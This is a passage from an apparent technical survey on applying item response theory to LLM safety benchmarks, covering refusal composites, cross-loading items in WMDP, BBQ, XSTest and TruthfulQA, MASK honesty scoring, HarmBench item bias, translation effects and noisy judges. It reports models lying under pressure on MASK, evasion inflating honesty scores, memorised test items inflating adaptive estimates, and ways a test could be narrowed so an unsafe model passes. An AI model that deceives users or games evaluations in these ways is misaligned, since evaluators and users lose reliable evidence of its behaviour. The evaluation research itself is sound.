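Reversing the OR-Bench score in the refusal composite of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.96 because it increased the variance of the average. If three scores each have variance 1 and their average correlation is r̄, the variance of their average is

(1 + 2r̄)/3.

Under the original scoring, r̄ is −0.18, because strict models do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and badly on OR-Bench. The variance of the composite is then 0.21. Reversing the OR-Bench scores raises r̄ to 0.78 and the variance to 0.85, about four times as large, while the measurement error stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a short test measures each benchmark with an error variance of 0.3. The error variance of the average is then 0.1, and the reversal raises the correlation between the estimated and true composites from √(0.21/0.31)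 = 0.83 to √(0.85/0.95) = 0.95, close to the change the researchers observed.

The same pattern held across seven composites, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between r̄ and how well 25 adaptive questions reproduced the composite. For the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench raised the result for 25 random questions from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of the selection methods achieved over random selection.

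Reversing a score makes the composite easier to measure but changes what a high value means. The reversed composite is highest for a model that refuses everything, even harmless requests. The original composite is high when a model declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones, which is closer to what most developers want. It is hard to measure because models differ less in that balance than in general strictness, and a test would need about four times as many questions to reach the same reliability. If the balance matters, reporting the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests separately is better.

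### Scores, traits and behavior in use

All these rank correlations measure how well a short test reproduces the result of the full benchmark. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, an accurate short version does too.

A trait estimate can also differ from the benchmark score it came from. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, says that an IRT trait is defined by the response model and is not the same as accuracy. Two models that Li and colleagues tested with ATLAS both scored 0.833 on WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, but had trait estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. Under the 2PL, the estimate depends on the summed discriminations of the questions a model passes. The trait estimate is a better summary than accuracy if the more discriminating questions measure more of the intended trait, but the response data alone cannot show whether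 they do.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that their scores depended on the evaluation protocol as well as the model. Construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, held for concrete categories of harm but failed substantially for normative and contextual ones. A small standard error on a contextual harm score would therefore give little assurance that the score measures contextual harm.

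Predicting behavior in use is harder still. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models inside scaffolds, programs that divide a task into steps and pass them to the model. With one simple scaffold, models failed one more benchmark case in every 14 than they did when questioned directly. For a question with a discrimination of 1.5 that a model passes half the time, this is equivalent to lowering θ by 0.19. For one that it passes 95 percent of the time, it is equivalent to lowering θ by 0.64. Asking more questions without the scaffold would not reduce this error.

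Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most evaluations before release provide limited evidence of how often undesired behavior will occur, because the prompts cover too little, don't represent ordinary use and are often recognizable as tests. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, instead replayed earlier conversations with a new model in place of the old one. In a study of GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time for categories of behavior whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release. Its estimates for these categories were also more accurate than those from deliberately challenging prompts in all four comparisons.

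An adaptive safety test selects prompts on which models disagree, so its pass rate does not directly measure how often a model will misbehave in ordinary conversations. To connect the two, an evaluator would have to collect both profiles and usage data for a set of released models and check whether the trait estimates predict the observed rates of misbehavior. With few models and rare failures, that relationship could be much less certain than the profile's standard errors indicate.

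## Questions that measure more than one trait

A profile is easiest to interpret when every question measures only one trait, but many safety questions measure at least two. A model can fail an honesty question because it doesn't know the answer, and it can seem ignorant of a hazardous subject because it declines to discuss it. The earlier calculations used invented loadings to show how ignoring a cross-loading biases a profile. Researchers have now analyzed enough real responses to identify some safety benchmarks with this problem.

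### General reasoning in safety benchmarks

The broadest evidence comes from Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a multidimensional IRT analysis of 100 open-weight models' responses to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety suite for Ai2's own Olmo 3 models. Ai2 fitted the IRT model without using any information about each benchmark's purpose, yet the fit produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

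Ai2 then correlated the models' estimates on both dimensions with their benchmark scores. Half of the benchmarks appear here:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with the safety axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Right answers | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Right answers | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | −0.16 | −0.84 |
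| WildJailbreak | Mostly refusing disguised harmful requests | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Right answers to questions that invite stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Refusing or failing to give right answers on hazardous subjects | −0.89 | 0.21 |

High values on the axis that Ai2 calls safety, shown in the last column, seem to mean that a model is less safe. Models that refuse more harmful requests score higher on HarmBench but lower on this axis. Ai2 does not explain the signs, but the likely reason is that the direction of an axis in a MIRT model is arbitrary until the analyst fixes it. Ranking models by the published axis without checking its direction would put the most compliant ones at the top. Multiplying the column by −1 corrects this, giving correlations of 0.90 for HarmBench, 0.53 for XSTest and −0.21 for WMDP.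 All later correlations with the safety axis use the corrected direction.

The benchmarks that correlate most strongly with the corrected axis mainly reward refusals, so the axis is close to refusal strictness. But Ai2 named the axis after seeing the results. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) criticizes exploratory analyses for this, because researchers who interpret the factors afterwards never test whether the data contradict their interpretation. Repeating the fit does not solve this problem, since the same data will tend to give the same axes. Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Each benchmark also contributes to the estimates that Ai2 correlates it with, which inflates the correlations, especially for benchmarks with many questions.

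These problems matter less for the exceptions, BBQ and WMDP. Both belong to the safety suite, but they correlate strongly with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Inflation cannot explain why they align with the axis they were not meant to measure.

The two dimensions also improve predictions for single questions. Ai2 correctly predicted 79 percent of held-out responses, compared with 70 percent when it assumed that a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. But the plain average score was slightly better for ranking models on randomly chosen held-out questions.

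### Mixed benchmarks and mixed questions

A benchmark score can depend on two traits because different questions measure different traits, or because individual questions measure both. Scoring the questions for each trait separately solves the first problem but not the second, since the result on each question would still depend on both traits.

XSTest accuracy depends on both how readily a model refuses and how well it tells safe prompts from unsafe ones. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the test as 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that superficially resemble unsafe prompts, for example because they use a word with two meanings. It reports a single accuracy for all 450. A model that refuses everything gets 44 percent and one that answers everything gets 56 percent, so opposite behaviors produce scores only 11 points apart. A high score requires telling the two kinds of prompt apart, which probably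 explains why XSTest correlates with general reasoning (0.46) almost as strongly as with safety (0.53). Reporting the refusal rate on each kind of prompt would separate the two traits.

According to Ai2, the 250 harmless prompts in WildJailbreak tend to measure general reasoning, but the other 2,000 prompts largely determine the overall score. We can therefore learn almost nothing about over-refusal from the correlation of 0.90 between the whole benchmark and safety.

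BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, has questions that measure more than one trait. In one question, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and a model that assumes the grandfather is struggling with the technology shows age bias. The model also has to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence in the text, so a weak model can answer incorrectly without being biased.

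Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had already found that BBQ's two halves correlate differently with capability. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of twelve capability benchmarks, which explained 71 percent of the variance. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and various safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher means safer. The correlation was −0.37 for BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the text does not settle the answer, and 0.77 for the disambiguated questions, where it does. As models become more capable, their average over both halves could therefore improve while they rely more on stereotypes in the ambiguous half. "Safetywashing" means presenting such capability gains as progress on safety.

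### What a WMDP score can mean

WMDP's correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning means that reasoning accounts for 79 percent of the variance in WMDP scores. Any separate trait of hazardous knowledge would have to appear in the other 21 percent, which also includes measurement error and the effect of refusals. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al.) reports similar correlations of −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity. In both pools, a model's performance on ordinary benchmarks mostly predicts its WMDP score, so the interesting models are those whose scores differ from that prediction.

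Ai2 reports no significant correlation between WMDP and safety, but this depends on its strict significance threshold of 0.01. For 100 independent models, a correlation of −0.21 has a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.01. Refusals would make the correlation positive, not negative. Ai2 counts a refusal as the desired response, so strict models would score higher on WMDP if they declined many of its questions.

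General ability probably explains the negative sign. MMLU-Pro correlates with the corrected safety axis at 0.21, so the more capable models in this pool are also slightly more likely to refuse harmful requests. If the two ability estimates correlate at about 0.2, the correlation between WMDP and safety after controlling for reasoning is only

(−0.21 + 0.89 × 0.2) / √((1 − 0.89²)(1 − 0.2²)) = −0.07.

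Refusal seems to have had little effect on WMDP scores overall for these 100 models, but the cross-loading may still be nonzero for some of them. A correlation across the pool can miss a few models that refuse a lot. The pool also contains only open-weight models from March 2025 or earlier, so the WMDP score of a new and unusually strict model may reflect refusal as well as knowledge.

For such a model, the score is ambiguous. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever it knows the answer, and otherwise guesses among the four options. Three very different models would then earn the same score when refusals and wrong answers both count as safe:

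| Share of answers it knows | Share of questions it declines | Right answers | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 71% | 25% | 75% |

The model in the last row would be dangerous if someone found a way around its refusals, while the one in the first row would have little to reveal. For tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly recommends examining safety scores alongside capability scores because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

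Accuracy well below 25 percent is less ambiguous. Ignorance alone can't explain it, because guessing would yield about 25 percent. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, chance accuracy has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so an accuracy of 20 percent is strong evidence that the model is declining some questions, avoiding right answers or failing to follow the answer format.

In all other cases, the evaluator needs a different design. The easiest change is to record refusals separately, as described earlier. This works if the model still answers a fair number of questions.

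If it does not, an evaluator could give some questions a harmless twin, which requires the same technical knowledge but asks about it in a setting that models have no reason to refuse. Suppose ten WMDP-style questions each load −0.8 on strictness and 1.6 on knowledge, the traits are independent with standard normal priors, and every response is equally likely to be right or wrong. The standard error of the knowledge estimate is then 0.54. Replacing five of the questions with harmless twins that load 1.6 on knowledge alone lowers it to 0.41. Replacing all ten would lower it to 0.37, but the evaluator would learn nothing about whether the model refuses the originals.

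Good twins are hard to write because the further a question moves from the hazardous subject, the more it measures general knowledge of biology or computing. A developer can instead give the original questions to a version of the model from before its refusal training, but outside evaluators often have no access to such a version.

In refusal tests, ignorance can also look like refusal. If a request requires specialist knowledge and the judge counts a useless reply as safe, a weak model that tries to help and fails still passes. Requests that any competent model can fulfill, such as HarmBench's request for a phishing email, measure strictness more cleanly.

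### Separating honesty from accuracy

TruthfulQA scores depend on both what a model knows and how candid it is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found that chat models' scores on the multiple-choice version had a rank correlation of 0.81 with general capability and 0.83 with the computation used in training. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests designed to measure similar things. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was only 0.675.

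With a correlation this high, a TruthfulQA score adds little to a capability score, at least in multiple-choice form, and a rise in the score is weak evidence of greater honesty. TruthfulQA may still measure something besides capability, because the developers with the most computing power may also put the most work into making their models truthful. Among early models, though, larger ones did worse because they repeated more misconceptions. The trend reversed only later, with even larger models.

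*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that separates honesty from accuracy. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. A pressure prompt gives the model a task where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement. Other prompts ask about the proposition neutrally, to find out what the model treats as true. A judge converts all the replies into answers to the proposition, and a program compares them.

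The comparison uses three quantities: the model's belief B, its statement under pressure S, and the truth T. Ren and colleagues define belief by behavior, as an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to deceive. The model is accurate if B = T and lies if S ≠ B. For a yes-or-no proposition, there are four possible combinations:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Is the statement true? | Accuracy | Honesty |
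|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | Accurate | Honest |
| True | False | No | Accurate | Lie |
| False | False | No | Inaccurate | Honest |
| False | True | Yes | Inaccurate | Lie |

A truthfulness test scores only the third column, so it gives the same score to the lying model in the second row and the honest but mistaken model in the third. It also gives the model in the last row credit for a lie that happens to be true.

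Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training computation (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). None of the models for which Ren and colleagues published detailed results was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. The share of lies ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2.

Some evidence suggests that these really are lies. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6 percent of cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. The automated judges are imperfect, however, and in a check of 150 examples, their scores agreed with those based on human labels 86.4 percent of the time.

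MASK does not remove every cross-loading. Its honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model also gets credit when it evades the question or has no consistent belief. Scale Labs acknowledges on its *MASK* leaderboard page that the score therefore rises for models whose beliefs are unclear. Suppose two models each lie in 40 percent of the cases where they have a consistent belief. A small model with consistent beliefs on 60 percent of the propositions lies on 24 percent of all propositions and scores 76. A large model with consistent beliefs on 90 percent lies on 36 percent and scores 64, so it looks less honest only because it knows more.

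This could account for part of the negative correlation with computation, because Ren and colleagues found that larger models had consistent beliefs more often. Another of their results suggests that cases without a belief dilute the score. They estimated how much each model values honesty by asking it to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that placed more value on honesty lied less, and this relationship was weaker when the researchers included cases without consistent beliefs.

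A model's refusal strictness affects its honesty score because the score counts evasion as not lying. About an eighth of the examples on the leaderboard ask the model to produce disinformation, and a model that declines all such requests avoids lying on them whether or not it is honest elsewhere. A model that lies in 60 percent of cases, is honest in 30 percent and evades in 10 percent would score 40. If its developer trained it to evade in half of the cases where it used to lie, its score would rise to 70, although it would make no more honest statements than before.

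The distinction affects release decisions because a developer could meet a limit on dishonesty just by making its model more evasive. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI set a limit of 50 percent on dishonesty and a week later announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 percent on MASK. In the model card, xAI argued that this result was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant.

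Scores have since risen considerably. The best result on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, is now above 96 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95 percent when it reasons before answering, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82 percent with extended reasoning and 72 percent without it. But the leaderboard page also reports that about 25 to 35 percent of responses are evasions or missing beliefs. If that range holds for the top model, only 61 to 71 percent of its responses are explicitly honest.

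Scoring each MASK example in stages would be better for a three-trait profile. The first stage records whether the model has a consistent belief, the second whether it commits to an answer under pressure, and the third whether that answer matches the belief. Only the third should define θH, and the evaluator can test whether that result also depends on knowledge or strictness. This is the same approach as separating refusals from wrong answers on WMDP.

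In 27 percent of the MASK leaderboard's examples, the prompt supplies the relevant facts and encourages the model to mislead the user about them. The model does not need to have learned those facts in training, so these examples should measure honesty with the least influence from knowledge.

### Does HarmBench measure one kind of refusal?

Ai2 found that HarmBench aligns closely with safety overall, but "refusal" may still combine several tendencies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested this by looking for a single tendency to decline harmful requests in data from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The paper starts from a theory of validity under which a test can measure an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results.

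HELM Safety has four datasets that might measure this tendency, but three are saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, at 0.67, leaves enough variation to analyze. Two language models judged each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave the best rating. This left 81 models and 398 usable items of three types:

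- 199 standard items, which make a harmful request directly
- 99 contextual items, which embed the request in a longer scenario
- 100 copyright items, which ask for protected text such as song lyrics

They hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted several IRT models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. Log-loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the fitted model gave to the response that actually occurred, so lower is better. The results are averages over five random splits:

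| Response model | Traits | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 0.63 |
| Rasch (equal discriminations) | 1 | 0.330 | 0.72 |
| 2PL with a guessing floor | 1 | 0.322 | 0.72 |
| 2PL, free loadings | 2 | 0.287 | 0.75 |
| 2PL, one trait per item type | 3 | 0.258 | 0.77 |
| 2PL, one trait per harm category | 7 | 0.255 | 0.77 |

Stewart and colleagues compare the three-trait model with the best one-trait model, which has a guessing floor. The three-trait model predicted better in all five splits, by 0.060 to 0.067. It also predicted better from all 20 random starting points in each split. A model with seven traits, one for each of HarmBench's subject categories, predicted slightly better still, but the gain was too small to justify the extra parameters.

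The plain one-trait 2PL did suspiciously badly. It contains the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training responses at least as well. The reported values of Akaike's criterion imply that it fitted them much worse, so the fitting procedure or its priors must have kept it from the best solution. The three-trait model with free loadings has the same problem, since it fitted the training data worse than the version with one trait per item type, which it should at least match. The exact gaps in the table are therefore unreliable. The conclusion that one trait is too few is safer because the Rasch models also support it, with log-loss falling from 0.330 with one trait to 0.263 with three.

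The test is also easier than predicting new models, because every model and item with hidden responses has other responses in the training data. An extra trait can improve predictions by capturing response patterns shared within a model family. Many of the 81 models come from the same few developers, so this probably explains some of the improvement.

Of the three traits, standard and contextual refusal are the most closely correlated, at 0.785. Copyright correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60, respectively. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright items depend mostly on what a model has memorized. A model that never learned a song's lyrics cannot reproduce them, so it passes without refusing anything. HarmBench is meant to measure refusal, but here it has the same problem as WMDP. Ai2, using a different pool of models, also found that the copyright items are much less aligned with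 safety than the rest of HarmBench and lean toward general reasoning.

After removing the copyright items, Stewart and colleagues compared a one-trait 2PL with a version that separates standard from contextual requests. The two-trait version still did better in all five splits, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed response from 0.75 to 0.76. Even this small gain may be partly a fitting problem, because the same one-trait 2PL had fitted poorly on the full data. Stewart and colleagues do not claim that the gain establishes two distinct attributes.

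If the split is real, a plausible cause is that contextual requests require the model to read a longer scenario and use its details, so a weak model may produce an answer too poor for the judges to call harmful. Context may also make the harmful purpose easier to recognize.

One score for standard and contextual requests is probably enough for a short profile. The two traits correlate at 0.785, so by the subscore calculation used earlier, they justify separate scores only if each score has a reliability above about 0.75. Ten well-matched questions of each type would give each score a reliability of 0.85, but the total would predict each trait almost as well, at 0.81. Combining scores works less well for copyright, because the total of the standard score and an equally reliable copyright score predicts standard refusal at only 0.65.

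These results qualify the three-factor solution for the eight safety benchmarks, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assumed that each benchmark measures one trait. They may have avoided the worst of the problem, because their version of HarmBench has 296 items, about as many as remain when the 100 copyright items are removed from the 400 text items.

### When developers' models differ on single items

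Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if models from two groups have different chances of passing it even though their estimated trait is the same. In symbols, for groups A and B and some value of θ,

P(x = 1 | θ, A) ≠ P(x = 1 | θ, B).

An item shows DIF when models from different groups have the same θ but different chances of passing it. A difference in average scores alone doesn't show DIF. If one developer's models are stricter overall, they should pass more items, and θ accounts for that.

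Only OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11, had enough models for a comparison between developers. The main method was the Mantel–Haenszel test, which sorts models into three bands by estimated refusal and compares the groups within each band. Take these invented results for one item:

| Band | OpenAI: pass, fail | Anthropic: pass, fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 1, 2 |
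| High | 6, 1 | 3, 1 |

In each band, the test multiplies OpenAI's passes by Anthropic's failures and divides by the number of models in the band. It adds up the results, and divides by the same sum for OpenAI's failures and Anthropic's passes:

(9/11 + 10/10 + 6/11) / (4/11 + 2/10 + 3/11) = 2.8.

At a given level of refusal, the odds of passing this item are 2.8 times as high for an OpenAI model as for other models. With so few models, chance could easily produce such a ratio. To set a cutoff, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of responses without any differential item functioning and recorded the most extreme item in each. They flagged a real item only if it was more extreme than 95 percent of these simulated items, which limits the chance of any false flag to about 5 percent.

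When models were matched on a single refusal trait, the Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they were matched separately on standard, contextual and copyright refusal, only one item remained flagged. A second method, based on logistic regression, flagged 17 items with the single trait and two with the three separate traits. With the seven harm categories, Mantel–Haenszel flagged two items, both about cybercrime.

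Matching models on a single score can lead to items being flagged as biased even when every item works the same way for both developers. Suppose one developer's models have a standard refusal of 0.5 and a copyright refusal of −0.5, and the other's have the reverse. Both have an overall refusal of 0, so they get the same score. On a copyright item with a loading of 1.5 and d = 0, they pass with probabilities of 0.32 and 0.68, respectively. The item looks biased unless the analyst matches the models on copyright refusal.

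Stewart and colleagues warn that the drop from 13 flags to one does not prove that this is what happened. The separate traits are estimated from the same items that are being checked for DIF, so they can hide real differences between developers. If one company trained its models to refuse every request about cybercrime, those models would score higher on a cybercrime trait, and no single cybercrime item would stand out. In the extreme case, an analyst who gave every item its own trait would never find any DIF.

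The strict cutoff also makes the improvement look larger than it is. Stewart and colleagues report results for a more lenient cutoff, set separately for each item, that about 20 of the 398 items (5 percent) should exceed by chance. With a single trait, 94 items exceeded it. With three traits, 50 did, which is still two and a half times the number expected by chance. Separating the traits removes much of the difference between the developers' models, but probably not all of it. Some of the remaining difference may come from shared training, because the simulations treat models from one developer as independent when they are not.

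The same tests flagged no items at the strict cutoff when comparing open-weight models with those available only through a company's service, although the two groups' average pass rates were 0.51 and 0.78. Groups can therefore differ greatly in strictness without detectable DIF. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can still differ on particular items even though their averages are nearly equal, at 0.87 and 0.89.

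### Drop it, model it or rewrite it

An evaluator who finds a cross-loading item can leave it out, estimate the cross-loading, or change the item so that it measures one trait.

Dropping items that measure more than one trait is the simplest choice when enough good items remain. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that a benchmark measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". By that rule, a refusal test should leave out HarmBench's copyright items, which would still leave nearly 300 others. BBQ has no clear place in a profile of refusal, honesty and hazardous knowledge. An item with odd results may just have a wrong answer key, so it makes sense to check the key first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes an IRT-based indicator that uses responses from 114 models to find likely errors. Of the 200 examples it ranked as most suspicious in seven benchmarks,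 95 percent were mislabeled.

Dropping items also narrows a test. Ai2 points out that someone could use estimates of which safety questions are most informative to remove those questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass. An evaluator who drops items should publish which ones and why.

An item that measures more than one trait can stay in the bank if we estimate its cross-loading, which is how strongly a second trait affects responses to it. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2026) does this for mathematics, with a table that links each question to one or more of 35 abilities. For safety, the approach makes most sense when the bank also has items that measure each trait alone. We would use clearly harmful requests to measure each model's strictness, and could then estimate how much strictness affects responses to each WMDP question.

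The main obstacle is the amount of data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports two- and three-trait fits for 15 small capability benchmarks. The analysis drew plausible parameter values in several separate runs and compared the runs using R̂, a statistic that should be very close to 1. With two traits, R̂ was 1.48 or higher on 14 of the 15 benchmarks, so the runs had not converged on the same answer. The three-trait fits were little better. Some of the disagreement may come from runs that found mirror images of the same solution, which fixing the axes would prevent. Resolving the rest would require more models or more items.

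Rewriting is the best choice for WMDP and TruthfulQA, because dropping them would leave the profile without any measure of hazardous knowledge or truthfulness, and a statistical correction depends on loadings that are hard to estimate from a small pool. The new items take work to write and many queries to run. Scale Labs kept only about 65 percent of the pressure prompts that people wrote for MASK. A yes-or-no proposition takes six queries: one under pressure, three repetitions of the neutral question, and two related questions to check consistency. Twenty such items would take 120 queries, so an honesty estimate could need several times as many queries as a refusal estimate from the same number of items. Recording refusals separately on WMDP requires no extra queries, and an evaluator would need harmless twins only for models that decline so many questions that too few answers remain.

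## When fitted item parameters do not hold for the model being tested

An adaptive test scores each new model with loadings and intercepts fitted on older ones. If items behave differently for the new model, its profile can be wrong, and the standard error will not reveal this because it is calculated as if the parameters were correct. The differential item functioning (DIF) between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is a mild case. Items may change more when an evaluator translates the prompts, tests a new generation of models or replaces the judge. A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test.

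### The same prompts in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, measured how translation affects a safety test. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from five developers, most at four randomness settings, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million responses.

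Their response model adds three language terms to the 2PL. The probability of a safe response is

P = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where θ is the model's safety, and α and β are the prompt's discrimination and its difficulty in English. The term γ is the extra difficulty of a language for every model and prompt. The term δ is one model's gain or loss of safety in that language, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in that language. All three are zero in English.

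Suppose an evaluator scores a Swahili test with the English parameters. If the prompts discriminate equally well, the estimate of θ will be off by δ − γ, minus the average τ of the selected prompts. The error from γ is the same for every model, so it does not change the ranking, but it could put a model on the wrong side of a release threshold. The error from τ depends on which prompts the algorithm selects. The median absolute value of τ was 0.46, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.68 if the values are normally distributed. Ten well-matched prompts with the average discrimination of 2.72 give a standard error of 0.23 without a prior. Variation in τ would raise the true standard error to about 0.32.

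Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English, although earlier studies had found that safeguards were weaker in languages with little training text. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok's responses were unsafe 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Poor comprehension does not explain the gap, because only 2.2 percent of Grok's responses showed that it had misunderstood the prompt. On a second dataset, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but these included eight GPT configurations, and eight Grok ones instead of 16. No single correction for a language will therefore work for every model, or even for one model on every set of prompts.

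Some prompts changed meaning in translation. For example, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", which a model has no reason to refuse. But translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, so fixing bad translations would not make the English parameters valid in other languages.

A single trait described the MultiJail results well. This is compatible with the two or three factors in the eight-benchmark suite, because MultiJail has no separate tests of over-refusal or truthfulness.

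Zhang and colleagues also tested their fitted model on held-out responses. When they held out a whole language, its AUROC was 0.875, while baselines that relied on each language's past results did no better than chance. When they held out a whole developer, its AUROC was 0.834, below the 0.863 of a lookup table of each prompt's average safety rate in each language. The start of an adaptive test on a new developer's model is a similar case, because none of that model's answers have yet been used to estimate θ.

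### New generations of models

Item behavior can also change between generations of one developer's models. Hu and colleagues flagged 3.8 percent of GSM8K questions as erratic using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and 8.9 percent using the newer Qwen3 models. On MATH, the share rose from 4.3 to 8.2 percent. They then used Qwen2.5 to choose 100 questions from each of six benchmarks and ranked six Qwen3 models on those questions. The rankings were almost perfect on three benchmarks, but on MATH about two of the fifteen pairs of models were in the wrong order. Refusal items may transfer less well than mathematics items, because a developer can change what a model declines without changing anything else about it.

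Saturation is easy to notice, because it leaves the standard error high. Training on the test items is harder to notice, and adaptive selection makes its effect worse. Suppose a model with θ = 0 has memorized the desired response to 30 percent of the bank, and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. On a fixed test with difficulties of 0, it passes 65 percent of the items, which gives an estimate of 0.41. An adaptive test keeps raising the difficulty until the model passes about half of the items, so the estimate settles where

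0.3 + 0.7σ(−1.5b) = 0.5,

or b = 0.61. If the model has memorized half the bank, the estimate will keep rising until the test runs out of harder items.

Reasoning before answering can change safety results a great deal. Among the Grok configurations without reasoning, 35.4 percent of responses to the English prompts were unsafe. For those with reasoning, the figure was about 8.6 percent, calculated from the averages that Zhang and colleagues report. If reasoning made every item easier to the same degree, a higher θ would account for the change. But reasoning may help a model recognize a disguised request and make no difference to a blunt one. In that case, a test calibrated mostly on models that answer immediately would overestimate a reasoning model's strictness whenever the test selected disguised requests.

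Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included some reasoning models in their pool, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, but they limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. If reasoning counted toward the limit, some models may have reached it before they answered. The pool also has few of the largest proprietary models. It has only "mini" and "nano" versions from OpenAI's GPT-5 generation, and three of the six Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4, lacked valid responses on at least one benchmark.

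A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared TruthfulQA scores collected two months apart for one model they accessed through an online service. The scores differed on 33.6 percent of the items, compared with 2.0 percent for ordinary resampling. Stored responses can reveal such changes. In a separate check, the team collected 500 responses from each of 16 such services, matched them to earlier records, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

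### Noisy and changing judges

When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reran models, TruthfulQA scores changed far more often than Do-Not-Answer scores. The TruthfulQA judge compares an answer with reference answers and applies a threshold, so a small change in wording can reverse the score.

Suppose that all of these changes come from a judge that reverses each score with probability ε. The chance of earning the point is then

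P′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

instead of P. The curve now runs from ε to 1 − ε, and its slope is lower by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the item discriminates less well. Two runs disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which allows us to estimate ε:

| | Do-Not-Answer | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that change between runs | 2.8% | 25% |
| Implied ε | 0.014 | 0.146 |
| Slope that remains | 97% | 71% |
| Information that remains at P = 0.50 | 94% | 50% |
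| Information that remains at P = 0.95 | 76% | 16% |

A TruthfulQA test would need twice as many well-matched items, or about six times as many easy ones, to reach the same precision. These figures probably overstate how much of the increase is due to the judge, because the models' own answers also vary between runs.

If the judge is equally noisy during calibration and testing, the fitted discriminations already reflect most of the loss, so the standard error is roughly right, though the evaluator needs more items. The result is worse if the calibration scores were clean and the test scores are noisy. A model that should pass 95 percent of a set of easy items might be scored as passing only 82 percent. If those items have a discrimination of 1.5, the model's estimated trait would be almost one unit too low.

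Averaging over repeated runs removes much of the random noise. Zhang and colleagues simulated responses that depended on a single trait, and the first component explained 24 percent of the variance with one run per prompt, 73 percent with ten and more than 85 percent with thirty. Someone who saw only single runs could easily conclude that the prompts had little in common.

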